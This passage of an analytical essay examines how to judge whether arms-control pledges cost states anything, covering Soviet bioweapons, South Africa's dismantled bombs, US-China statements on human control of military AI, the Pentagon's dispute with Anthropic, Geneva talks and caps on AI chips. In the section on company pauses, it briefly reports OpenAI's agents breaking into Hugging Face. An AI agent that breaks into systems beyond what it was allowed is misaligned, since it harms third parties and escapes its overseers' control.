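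Analysts may also wrongly assume that a rival reasons as they do. In the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Assessing the Biological Weapons Threat* (2014), Christopher Davis, a former British intelligence analyst who helped debrief Pasechnik, describes a "nuclear blindness" among Western officials before 1989. They believed nuclear weapons were the answer to every threat, so they found it hard to imagine why anyone would want biological ones.

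In 1986, before either defection, the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* correctly accused the Soviet Union of maintaining an offensive capability in breach of the convention. But the agency also accused Moscow of supplying toxins for use in Southeast Asia, a charge many scientists have since disputed, so readers could not easily have told which accusation to believe.

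Satellite images of Sverdlovsk from the spring of 1979 showed activity that nobody noticed at the time. According to the National Security Archive, analysts went back to the images only after reports of an outbreak there reached the West, and then found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the military compound. The images made it more likely that an accident had happened at the compound, but could not show whether it was making weapons or vaccines.

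Inspectors can sometimes establish what a facility was for. At the same House Committee on Foreign Affairs hearing, Amy Smithson, an expert on biological weapons, described how United Nations inspectors exposed Iraq's program in the 1990s. Iraq said that a production line at its Al Hakam plant made a biological pesticide. The pesticide would have needed particles of at least 150 microns, but those in the inspectors' sample were 10 microns or less, which suited a weapon meant to be inhaled. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted producing anthrax and botulinum toxin.

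American and British inspectors had less success with the Soviet program. They first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991, and Alibek says the Soviet side covered up the evidence as best it could. The inspectors left more suspicious than they had arrived, but without proof.

In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive program in violation of the convention. His admission is strong evidence that the program existed, because Russia gained little from embarrassing itself and the admission matched what the defectors had said. It is much weaker evidence that the program ended. Russia promised in September 1992 to open its military biological sites, but talks on access collapsed in 1996, and Zilinskas wrote twenty years later that the sites were still closed. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia again claimed that the Soviet work had been purely defensive. Historians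 still cannot show how much of the program Russia gave up after 1992, let alone what it lost by doing so.

### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa also built its weapons in secret and destroyed many of the records, but it let inspectors check what it had done. On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that the country had completed six of a planned seven nuclear devices and had since dismantled them. He had ordered the dismantling in February 1990, and South Africa had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991.

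Before the announcement, the government destroyed the weapon designs and many other papers. This kept the designs from spreading, but it also removed evidence of why earlier governments had wanted the bomb and who had helped them build it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear materials, reconstructed the history of South Africa's uranium. All of the country's nuclear devices used highly enriched uranium from the same pilot plant. Uranium that enters such a plant either leaves as enriched product or depleted waste, or stays in the equipment. The inspectors could therefore use the plant's surviving operating records and measurements of the waste to calculate how much weapon material it could have made. They compared the result with the amount South Africa had declared.

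The early figures did not fully balance, and the inspectors took many months to conclude that the declared stock was consistent with what the plant could have produced. They also checked records of uranium transfers between the nuclear corporation and the weapon builders, interviewed staff, and watched workers fill two test shafts in the Kalahari Desert. The evidence of restraint is therefore strong, and little of it depends on de Klerk's word. The African National Congress, which won power in 1994, had access to the sites and the people who had worked there, and it could have embarrassed its predecessors by revealing a hidden bomb. Its failure to report one suggests that none existed.

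De Klerk said South Africa gave up its bombs because it no longer needed them. The country had feared an invasion by Soviet-backed forces, and planned to reveal its weapons to Western governments in a crisis so that they would come to its aid. In December 1988 Cuba agreed to withdraw its 50,000 troops from Angola, and by late 1989 the Cold War was ending. De Klerk also said the weapons had become an obstacle to better foreign relations.

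The timing supports de Klerk, because the threat receded shortly before he acted. South Africa had also nearly finished a plant that could have made more advanced weapons, which is some evidence that earlier leaders had meant to keep the weapons. Critics suspect another motive, that de Klerk's government did not want a black-led government to inherit the bomb. He released Nelson Mandela in the same month that he ordered the dismantling, so the dates fit this explanation equally well. The two motives are compatible, and the government probably destroyed the papers that might have shown which mattered more.

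South Africa gave up almost no capability by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because de Klerk had already decided to dismantle the bombs. That decision, made in 1990, gave up six working weapons with no substitute, but by then they had lost most of their purpose. Giving them up in 1987, when South African troops were fighting Cubans in Angola, would have been a much greater sacrifice. The decision also left de Klerk's successors without the option of keeping a bomb, and his government may have counted that as an advantage.

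## Pledges to keep humans in control of military AI

A pledge to keep a person in control of a weapon gives inspectors much less to measure than South Africa's disarmament did, when they could check the state's claims by measuring uranium. The same drone may wait for an operator's approval or attack without it, depending on its software and its orders. The wording of the pledge also matters more, because "human control" can mean anything from approving every shot to switching a system on.

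### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Xi Jinping met US President Joe Biden in Lima. The White House reported that they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and Beijing's account included the same commitment. Neither government defined human control or offered a way to check it.

The United States had already made a broader commitment on its own. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of nuclear policy, committed it to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. This commitment covers the warning that reaches the president and the steps that follow an order, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision. Letting software alone judge whether enemy missiles were on their way would therefore have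 violated US policy, but arguably not the promise to China.

Biden's statement almost certainly required the United States to give up nothing at the time, though it may have made a later change of policy slightly more awkward. Automatic retaliation did have American supporters. In 2019 two deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that new missiles might leave a president too little time to respond and that the country needed an automated system. But they made this argument in a magazine, not on behalf of a military service seeking funds for such a system. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre and wanted AI almost everywhere else in the armed forces, said that nuclear command was the one area where he would pause.

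China's baseline is harder to establish. China did not join the United States, Britain and France when they promised human control of nuclear weapons in 2022. It may have wanted to keep its options open, or just disliked signing a text that three rivals had written. The Communist Party guards its authority over nuclear weapons closely, which makes a plan for automatic launch unlikely. But the Pentagon believes that China is building the ability to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before the enemy's missiles land. A government with only minutes to decide has more use for a machine that decides quickly, so the promise could come to restrict China more than it did in 2024.

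### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

Xi and President Donald Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI, which the administration calls "super intelligence", or SI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing it in three ways. The broadest was that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

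These are very different promises. If a general orders an attack by a thousand drones that then pick their own targets, that order alone would satisfy a promise to involve a human in launching a major operation. A promise to involve a human in any military decision would also require somebody to take part in choosing the targets. Bessent did not define "major" or say whether a person who merely watches a screen and could press a stop button is "involved".

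A state gives up almost nothing under the narrowest reading of the pledge, because it is hard to think of a military that wants a computer to start a major operation without telling anyone. The broadest reading would rule out weapons that several armies are developing.

No official text settles which reading is right. In China's account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, written by 杨 and 王 (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua, Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. The account mentions no weapons or military decisions, and it presents the sentence as Xi's advice, not as a joint agreement. According to both that account and the official English version, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan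 for a relationship of "strategic stability".

The understanding may still be real despite the omission, since such accounts are short and Xi's words are compatible with Bessent's. But in 2024 both governments published the operative sentence, whereas in 2026 the only source for the military part is a description by Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

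Bessent listed the understanding among the main achievements of Trump's trip, which gave him a reason to make it sound substantial. He also said it had "nothing to do with competition" between the two countries over AI. An agreement that leaves the competition untouched is unlikely to make either side give up a weapon it thinks it needs to stay ahead. But his American audience might have objected to concessions to China, so he also had a reason to play down the cost.

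Two months earlier, the governments had agreed to two more concrete but less restrictive measures. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that they set up a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, due to meet by November, and a communication channel for serious incidents. It was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Like the Cold War hot line, the channel doesn't limit any weapons. But it could provide useful evidence, because a government that reported an accident with its own autonomous weapon would be admitting that it had one.

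### The Pentagon's rules and its budget

Whether the understanding stops anything depends on what the United States was planning before Shenzhen. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Appropriate" is loose enough to mean either that a person approves each target or that a person decides beforehand where and when a weapon may find and attack targets by itself.

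The directive bans no class of autonomous weapon. It requires senior officials to review certain weapons before development and again before fielding, but lets the deputy secretary waive the review for an urgent military need. It also exempts some systems, including operator-supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden mass attacks. A pledge that humans will be "involved" therefore adds little to the directive unless it means that a person must approve each attack.

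The budget shows much greater ambition than the rule does. In 2025 the Pentagon created the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over an earlier effort to field thousands of cheap drones. The group had $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for it for 2027, about 240 times as much. The request came months before Shenzhen, so officials are unlikely to have added weapons to it just to bargain them away there.

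Most of this money depended on a law separate from the yearly appropriations. The Pentagon's budget summary gives a figure for autonomous and remotely operated systems that seems to cover largely the same money. Only about $15 billion of that figure was in the base request, which goes through the yearly appropriations, and the rest was mandatory funding. Congress had approved neither part when the Pentagon published the summary. If Congress refuses the mandatory money, the United States will end up with far fewer drones than the request implies, but the understanding with China will not be the reason.

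Few of the projects would have to stop under Bessent's narrowest wording. In January 2026 the Pentagon offered a $100 million prize for software that turns a commander's plain-language orders into instructions for a drone swarm. The software would comply because a person gives the order. The Air Force's unmanned jets, which are to fly alongside crewed fighters, would comply even more easily if the service keeps its promise that people will decide when the jets fire.

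Cheap attack drones are a harder case. Their radio links are easy to jam, so a drone that can pick a target after losing contact is worth much more in a war like the one in Ukraine. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026), another Reuters report, cites a campaigner who points to media accounts of early use of fully autonomous systems there. A rule requiring a person to take part in every decision to attack would remove the drone's advantage when its link is jammed.

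The pledge could also affect missile defence. A space-based interceptor has only a few minutes to hit a missile while its engines are burning, so a person may only have time to switch the system to automatic beforehand. This would break the pledge if shooting down another country's missiles is a "major military action" and switching the system to automatic doesn't count as involvement.

The pledge's cost depends more on its wording than on the size of the budget. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of the group's $54.6 billion would go to weapons that have to attack without an operator. On the broad reading, the pledge would stop about $5.5 billion of planned spending, or $1.5 billion if Congress funded only the same proportion of the request as the base budget covers. On the narrow reading, it would stop no spending, regardless of how much Congress funded.

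### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute in early 2026 forced officials to say which limits on military AI they would not accept. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The Pentagon then wanted its AI suppliers to permit every lawful use. Anthropic agreed to most military uses but insisted on exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

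Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to drop the exceptions. The company refused. That day Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth said he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government had mostly kept for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California suspended the measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a parallel designation.

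Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person. He left open the later use of such weapons, conceding that they might prove important for national defence, and offered to help with research to make them more reliable. He also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

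The Pentagon answered that it had no interest in either use. It called mass surveillance of Americans illegal and said it did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said the department had to prepare for what China might do and would not sign away its ability to defend the country. Officials also worried about having to consult a supplier during an emergency.

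Both sides had other motives. Anthropic sells its models partly on a reputation for safety, and the Pentagon was negotiating with several suppliers who would notice any concession. But readers can test the arguments against what the Pentagon did, because it would have acted differently depending on whether it planned to use the technology, wanted to keep its options open or objected to suppliers having control.

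If the Pentagon planned a weapon that kills without human involvement, there should be a project that needed Anthropic's model for it, but none has become public. Large language models are also an odd choice for guiding a small drone, which needs fast, light software on board, although they could help select targets or direct a swarm.

An objection to supplier control explains the surveillance dispute better than a wish to keep the use available. Officials called the use illegal but still refused to promise a company that they would not do it. However, the two sides disagreed about what was illegal, which weakens this argument. If analysing purchased data in bulk is lawful, Anthropic's exception would have stopped the Pentagon from doing something it was free to do and might have wanted to do.

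The Pentagon made an agreement with OpenAI the same night. According to the text OpenAI published, the military may not use its system to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, and the contract cites the January 2023 directive. That directive seldom requires a person to approve each target, so the Pentagon gave up very little. OpenAI said the contract fixed the rules as they stood at signing, while critics thought a new policy could loosen them. Either way, the Pentagon would accept a supplier's limit that repeated its own policy, but not one that went further.

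This fits a wish to keep options open at least as well as it fits an objection to supplier control. The Pentagon punished Anthropic severely and gave up a model that its staff were already using on classified networks, so it evidently cared about more than a drafting point. None of this amounts to a plan, although officials were preparing the $54.6 billion request at about the same time. A law from Congress with the same two exceptions would be a better test, because if the Pentagon opposed that too, it could not cite supplier control as its reason.

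### The Geneva conference

From 16 November 2026, the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Governments had banned blinding lasers under the same convention in 1995. Most of the 128 members wanted a treaty, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed one, arguing that existing humanitarian law was enough.

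If Bessent's broadest version is accurate, the American position needs explaining, because a government that has truly agreed to involve a person in every military decision should lose nothing more by accepting a binding rule that requires the same. One explanation is that the understanding with China is much narrower than the rules under discussion in Geneva. Another is that American officials expected Russia to sign a treaty and ignore it, leaving only the United States bound in practice.

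日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a US working paper of 4 November. The United States preferred a non-binding document because governments could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomy, properly used, could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It proposed to finish a first edition of the document by the end of 2029.

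These arguments predate the Pentagon's spending plans. In Breaking Defense (2023), a State Department spokesman said that it was "not the right time" to negotiate a binding agreement, partly because governments still disagreed about which weapons they were discussing. In 2024 the United States told the United Nations that humanitarian law already provided the framework, and pointed to draft articles that it and other states had based on that law. American diplomats took this position under Biden, before the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group existed, and might have opposed a treaty in 2026 even if no drones were on order, so their opposition is weak evidence of what the group plans to buy.

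A state can also support a treaty without giving up much. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the convention's members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. Many of the 163 had no autonomous weapons to give up, and the vote bound none of them. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that support a legally binding instrument (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*), so some governments probably voted for talks without being committed to the binding instrument the campaigners want.

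The drafting was more revealing than the votes. The convention works by consensus, so every member has a veto. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an account that favours a treaty, describes how supporters spent the last night weakening the text to satisfy the two countries. At about two in the morning they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", leaving its legal force open. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

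Russia was thus unwilling to discuss restrictions even in a document that might never bind it. This may suggest that it had weapons to protect, but the evidence is weak because Russia's obstruction was not limited to these weapons. It had blocked the conference's agenda on the first day, and delegates heard that the Russians had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind.

Russia's stubbornness also makes the American position harder to judge. Once Russia was certain to use its veto, the United States no longer had to reveal how far it would go to stop a treaty. Løvold blames both countries for the result, while the AP summary in Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the softer text to Russia's opposition. The final report names no objectors, as 日本時事新聞 notes. It gives a group of experts until 2028 to write a document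 and recommend whether it should be binding.

The experts had already agreed in September on text that describes the weapons in more detail. Their working definition, in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The September report excludes attacks in which a person decides on the specific target and the timing, which exempts many guided missiles already in service. It calls for responsible human command, suitable limits on the targets, area and duration of an attack, and a way to stop the weapon where feasible. A military that already follows Directive 3000.09 could accept most of this without cancelling anything.

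The report omits the two bans that the International Committee of the Red Cross most wanted, on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour nobody can predict. Some governments would not accept the second ban, despite its wide support. Since no commander wants an unpredictable weapon, their refusal suggests they feared the ban would also cover weapons they did want. Software that learns from data is hard to predict in every situation, so a broad ban might cover much of it.

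China has avoided this difficulty by defining the problem narrowly. In a 2022 working paper, it called for a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. The ban would cover only weapons that have every feature on a list, including that nobody can stop them once they start and that they can learn beyond what humans expect. Hardly any army would buy such a weapon, so China could support the ban while building nearly every autonomous weapon it might plausibly want.

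### Indicators of a cost

The following table applies the kinds of evidence from the historical cases to a pledge to keep humans in control. The American record is far more open than China's, although secret budgets and closed meetings leave gaps. China publishes its total defence spending but little about individual weapons, and researchers have had to trace some of its military AI purchases through notices to suppliers.

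| Indicator | Would point to a cost | Would not | Public in the United States? | Public in China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | A definition that covers a weapon already planned | A general promise of human involvement | Only Bessent's description of the 2026 understanding | A sentence on human control of AI, with no military detail |
| Program budget | The armed forces drop or redesign a funded weapon and cite the pledge | Congress refuses the money, or the weapon fails its tests | Mostly, except for classified programs | Only broad totals |
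| Internal rules | Officials start refusing weapons that they would have approved before | Officials restate an existing rule | The directive is public; reviews and waivers mostly are not | Very little |
| Military lobbying | Commanders oppose the pledge or demand a replacement | Commanders stay silent after the president decides | Often, through hearings and letters | Almost never |
| Supplier contracts | The military accepts a limit stricter than its own policy | The contract repeats existing law and policy | Partly, when companies publish terms or sue | Some purchase notices, rarely the terms |
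| Positions in talks | A government gives up an exemption that it had argued for | A government votes for a general resolution | Working papers are public; closed drafting is not | The same |
| Weapons in service | Units add human approval to a weapon that worked without it | Units keep an approval step that they always had | Sometimes, through tests and exercises | Parades and state media show the weapons, seldom the software |

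## Limits on AI development

A promise to limit AI development would be easier to check than a promise of human control, because the most capable models need large amounts of hardware that outsiders can count. American and Chinese officials now have a dialogue on AI. If they ever agreed on such a limit, it might cap the advanced chips a country buys, the size of the data centers that house them, or the computation a developer may use to train a model. Counting would help to show whether each country kept its promise, but not what it gave up by doing so.

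### Plans that belong to companies

The US government planned the battleships it gave up in 1922, and Congress voted on them in public. Private companies plan most AI development, so the baseline for a national cap is mostly the sum of what those companies would have done without it. There may be no government estimate of that total. An observer who adds up the companies' plans can easily count the same data center twice, once for the company that will build it and again for the company that will rent it.

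Companies' plans, like the Navy's, should be discounted for the chance that they won't be funded. *AI data centers*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware, reports that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Companies that spend more than they bring in have to use up savings, borrow or sell shares, so investors can refuse to pay for a plan much as Congress could. If investors stopped funding data centers just after a government signed a cap, the cancellations would look like a sacrifice made for the treaty, even though they would have happened without it.

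The plans also go out of date within months. According to Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, the fastest construction of a leading data center took around four months, and the fastest schedule for one that draws a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, is twelve months. The keel of the battleship *South Dakota* was laid only after a wait of more than three and a half years. The last plan made before a pledge was a good baseline for ships, but for AI it may be a poor guide to what companies would otherwise have been doing two years later.

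Civilian and military AI use the same hardware, so a state that accepts a cap on chips gives up commercial products along with any weapons. Nobody can say how much of the loss fell on the armed forces without knowing how the country would have divided its chips between civilian and military use. Dasdan (2025) argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that because the hardware is shared, a state cannot restrict military AI while permitting civilian AI. That is true of a cap on chips, but a government can still forbid its army to use a particular weapon, whatever chips the country owns.

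### Records of chips, buildings and money

| Indicator | Who holds the record | When it appears | How someone could stage or misread it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip orders | Chip makers and their customers | Orders mostly stay private; sales appear in quarterly accounts | Buyers rush to order before a cap, or wait for a better chip |
| Power contracts | Utilities, grid operators and regulators | Often years before a site opens | Developers request power in several places and build in one |
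| Building permits | Local authorities | Usually before construction | Shell companies hide the owner, and a permit obliges nobody to build |
| Construction seen from space | Satellite companies and intelligence agencies | Days or weeks after the picture | An empty hall can look like a full one |
| Public compute budgets | Finance ministries and legislatures | Usually once a year | Ministers announce the same money twice, or cut it for other reasons |
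| Company investment plans | Boards and executives | With quarterly results or at a launch | A headline total covers many years and money nobody has raised |
| Securities filings | Listed companies and market regulators | Quarterly in the United States, sooner for major events | Companies list every imaginable risk, and unlisted firms file little |
| Lobbying disclosures | Legislatures | Quarterly in the United States | Reports give the subject and the spending but not the position |

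Many of these records cost little to create. A government that wanted credit for a sacrifice could encourage its companies to announce enormous data centers before the talks, apply for permits and power, and later withdraw the applications. A non-refundable order for chips is much better evidence, because someone would have to spend a lot of money to fake it.

Outsiders seldom see orders for AI chips, but they can estimate sales. Epoch AI does this for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, whose chips provide the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. It works mainly from the chip makers' accounts, which are published late and do not always follow calendar quarters. When Epoch AI estimated how much power AI chips were using at the end of 2025, it filled in missing sales figures by assuming that sales at three of the companies had kept growing at their average rate since early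 2024. This is reasonable for estimating a trend but not for detecting restraint, because if a country had stopped buying chips that quarter, the estimate would still have shown its purchases growing.

A real slowdown in sales can also mislead. Epoch AI found weak signs in 2026 that growth was slowing, but noted that the cause might be a lull between generations of chips. An observer who saw such a lull just after a summit could easily attribute it to the summit.

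Data centers are hard to hide, but a full list of them is also hard to compile. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 survey, estimated that its dataset captured 10 to 20% of existing capacity. Suppose that an observer has a 15% chance of finding any given project. By the rule for silent archives, a search that finds nothing then raises the probability that there is no project from 50% to only 54%. The chance of detection is surely higher for the largest sites, which cover a lot of land and need their own power lines.

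Satellite images and permits also don't show who will use the chips. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1, a data center that held the record for computing capacity in late 2024, and Anthropic as its user. A company could therefore cancel its own data center, citing a pledge, and rent somebody else's, perhaps in another country. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes an attempt to estimate how much capacity five leading developers use, whoever owns it.

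Electricity use is an even less reliable guide. Dasdan points out that a government could attribute heavy consumption to cloud services, scientific computing or cryptocurrency, and that countries expand their grids for many reasons. This is a strong objection to inferring AI plans from a national power budget, but a weaker one for a single site where an observer already knows what the building is for.

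Public budgets are useful evidence about computers that governments buy themselves, but governments also cancel these purchases for reasons unrelated to arms control. In August 2024 a new British government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying its predecessor had never set aside the money. It revived the supercomputer the following June. If Britain had signed a limit on computing between those dates, the cancelled supercomputer would have looked like something it gave up under the agreement.

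Securities filings are better evidence than launch announcements because American companies can face lawsuits for misleading their investors. The most useful comparison is between the last filing before a cap and the first one after it. If a company wrote off deposits on chips and named the cap as the reason, that would come close to proving that the cap cost it money. A warning that regulation might harm the business proves very little, since companies publish such warnings every year.

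Companies that lobby against a cap use up money and goodwill, as the armed services did when they fought for their weapons. But a company may support a cap because it will hurt rivals more, so its support doesn't prove that the country loses nothing. Finke expects companies with a stake in AI to work hard to meet any condition that would relax a limit, whatever the condition's purpose. A sudden rise in such lobbying would suggest that the limit had begun to stop them from doing something they wanted to do.

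### A cap on chip purchases

Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that one state's purchases follow the same trend and that it promises never to buy more than twice today's amount in a quarter. If purchases double every *d* months, the share it forgoes in the quarter *t* months from now is

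share forgone = 1 − 2 / 2^(*t*/*d*)

with any negative result counted as zero. The cap does nothing for the first nine months, because the state would not have reached it anyway. After two years the state would have been buying about 6.3 times today's amount, so by keeping to 2 it forgoes about 69%.

| Purchases double every | Cap starts to matter after | Purchases after two years without the cap | Forgone in that quarter | Forgone over the whole two years |
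|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 9 months | 9 months | 6.3 times today's | 69% | 38% |
| 18 months | 18 months | 2.5 times today's | 21% | 4% |

A government could sign this cap, receive praise for nine months and withdraw without having given up any chips. The estimated share forgone also depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions were growing about sixfold a year in 2023. An observer who extended that rate for two years would have put the share forgone at 94%.

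The unit in which a cap is set could matter as much as the trend. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the number of chips in leading systems and the performance of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. At that rate, each doubles in about eighteen months. If a state's purchases followed the same pattern, a cap on the number of chips would belong in the second row of the table, and a cap on computing capacity in the first. The state could accept the looser cap, on the number of chips, and still add capacity by buying better ones.

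The loss of chips is also larger than the loss of capability. Finke notes that a cap on training computation would not pause AI, even if it were below the amount developers commonly use, because they would keep improving their data and algorithms. These improvements partly substitute for chips. To subtract their effect from the loss, an observer would have to estimate how much of the research behind them depended on having the chips, since developers use a lot of computation to test new algorithms.

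### Six weeks at Anthropic

Nobody can yet examine a national cap of this kind, but a company has publicly delayed a large training run. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

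The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

Starting a training run six weeks late can delay its results by only a few days, because other research continues in the meantime. Suppose a run would take twelve weeks, but during the six-week wait researchers find improvements that let it reach the same result in nine. The model is then three weeks late instead of six. The delay to dangerous capabilities is smaller still if they come from a later model, whose arrival depends more on the pace of research than on when this run starts.

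The estimate assumes that research continues during the pause. If Anthropic could make little progress without the new model, or had idled its researchers and chips as well, the delay would be much closer to six weeks. The figure comes from a model of how AI speeds up AI research, and nobody can check that model against past experience. Lifland thinks the figure is slightly too low. It covers only the pretraining pause. Rojas reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from making its models more capable to projects such as alignment, which would slow the research itself.

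A developer may give up more by making a less conspicuous promise. Anthropic said it would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop its successors. Lifland estimates that this wait, if it continued throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used a model from Lifland's group and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Gould and Bostock still consider these delays small, because researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

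Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, because a company that releases a model six weeks late may lose customers to a rival even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same day.

The November starting date is the baseline here, and the public has only Anthropic's word for it. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), which quotes the announcement, asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would use the pause for the later stages of their training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an insider would expose such a trick. This is somewhat reassuring, but an employee could do so only if the real schedule were clear to the staff. The transfer of more than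 100 people is better evidence of a sacrifice, because a normal pause between training runs would not require it.

Investors do not seem to have expected a heavy loss. The newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. But this is weak evidence about the delay, because the same essay proposed laws that would also slow Anthropic's competitors, and a share price reflects expected profits rather than capability.

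Other companies have stopped training for their own reasons. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If a government had promised a short pause in training that week, OpenAI might have given up nothing by complying.

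Speaking to Fortune (2026) that September, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc slowdowns. Publishing training schedules in advance would also give outsiders the baseline they lacked in November, but it would give companies a reason to publish ambitious schedules.

### Unable or unwilling

Since October 2022, American export controls have restricted which chips Nvidia may sell to China. Nvidia responded by making weaker versions for that market, first the A800 and H800, and then the H20 after the United States tightened the rules in October 2023. China's purchases of AI chips have at times fallen sharply, and an observer who looked only at sales might have taken this for restraint. Epoch AI estimates sales of each chip and converts them into the number of H100s, Nvidia's leading chip at the time, that would provide the same computing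 power.

| Quarter | Chips made for China | Units sold | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| July to September 2023 | A800 and H800 | 85,000 | 66,000 |
| October to December 2023 | A800 and H800 | 29,000 | 23,000 |
| January to March 2024 | H20 | 139,000 | 21,000 |
| October to December 2024 | H20 | 325,000 | 49,000 |

Chip sales to China fell by about two thirds in the quarter when the export rules changed, and the rule change is enough to explain the drop. By the end of 2024, Chinese customers were buying almost four times as many of these chips as in the summer of 2023 but getting about a quarter less computing power. Buyers who accept that many inferior chips probably want more computing power than they can get, so the drop in sales was not restraint on China's part.

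Domestic production is harder to judge. Epoch AI's estimates for two Huawei chips are the same in every quarter of 2024, at 100,000 of one and 12,500 of the other. This probably reflects a lack of data rather than a production quota, because Epoch AI had no revenue figures to work from and warns readers not to take its ranges for these chips too literally.

A state may also refuse to buy chips for reasons unrelated to limiting AI. In the summer of 2025, after Washington again allowed sales of the H20, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. They raised security concerns, and they also wanted customers for Chinese chip makers. China still wanted to develop AI without depending on an American supplier. A refusal would show restraint only if the buyer could get the chips and did not replace them with others.

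American restraint could also slow AI development in China. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less capable models to imitate and worse algorithms to steal. If both governments promised to slow down and Chinese progress then slowed, part of the change might be a side effect of the American slowdown. Beijing could claim credit for it without having cancelled anything.

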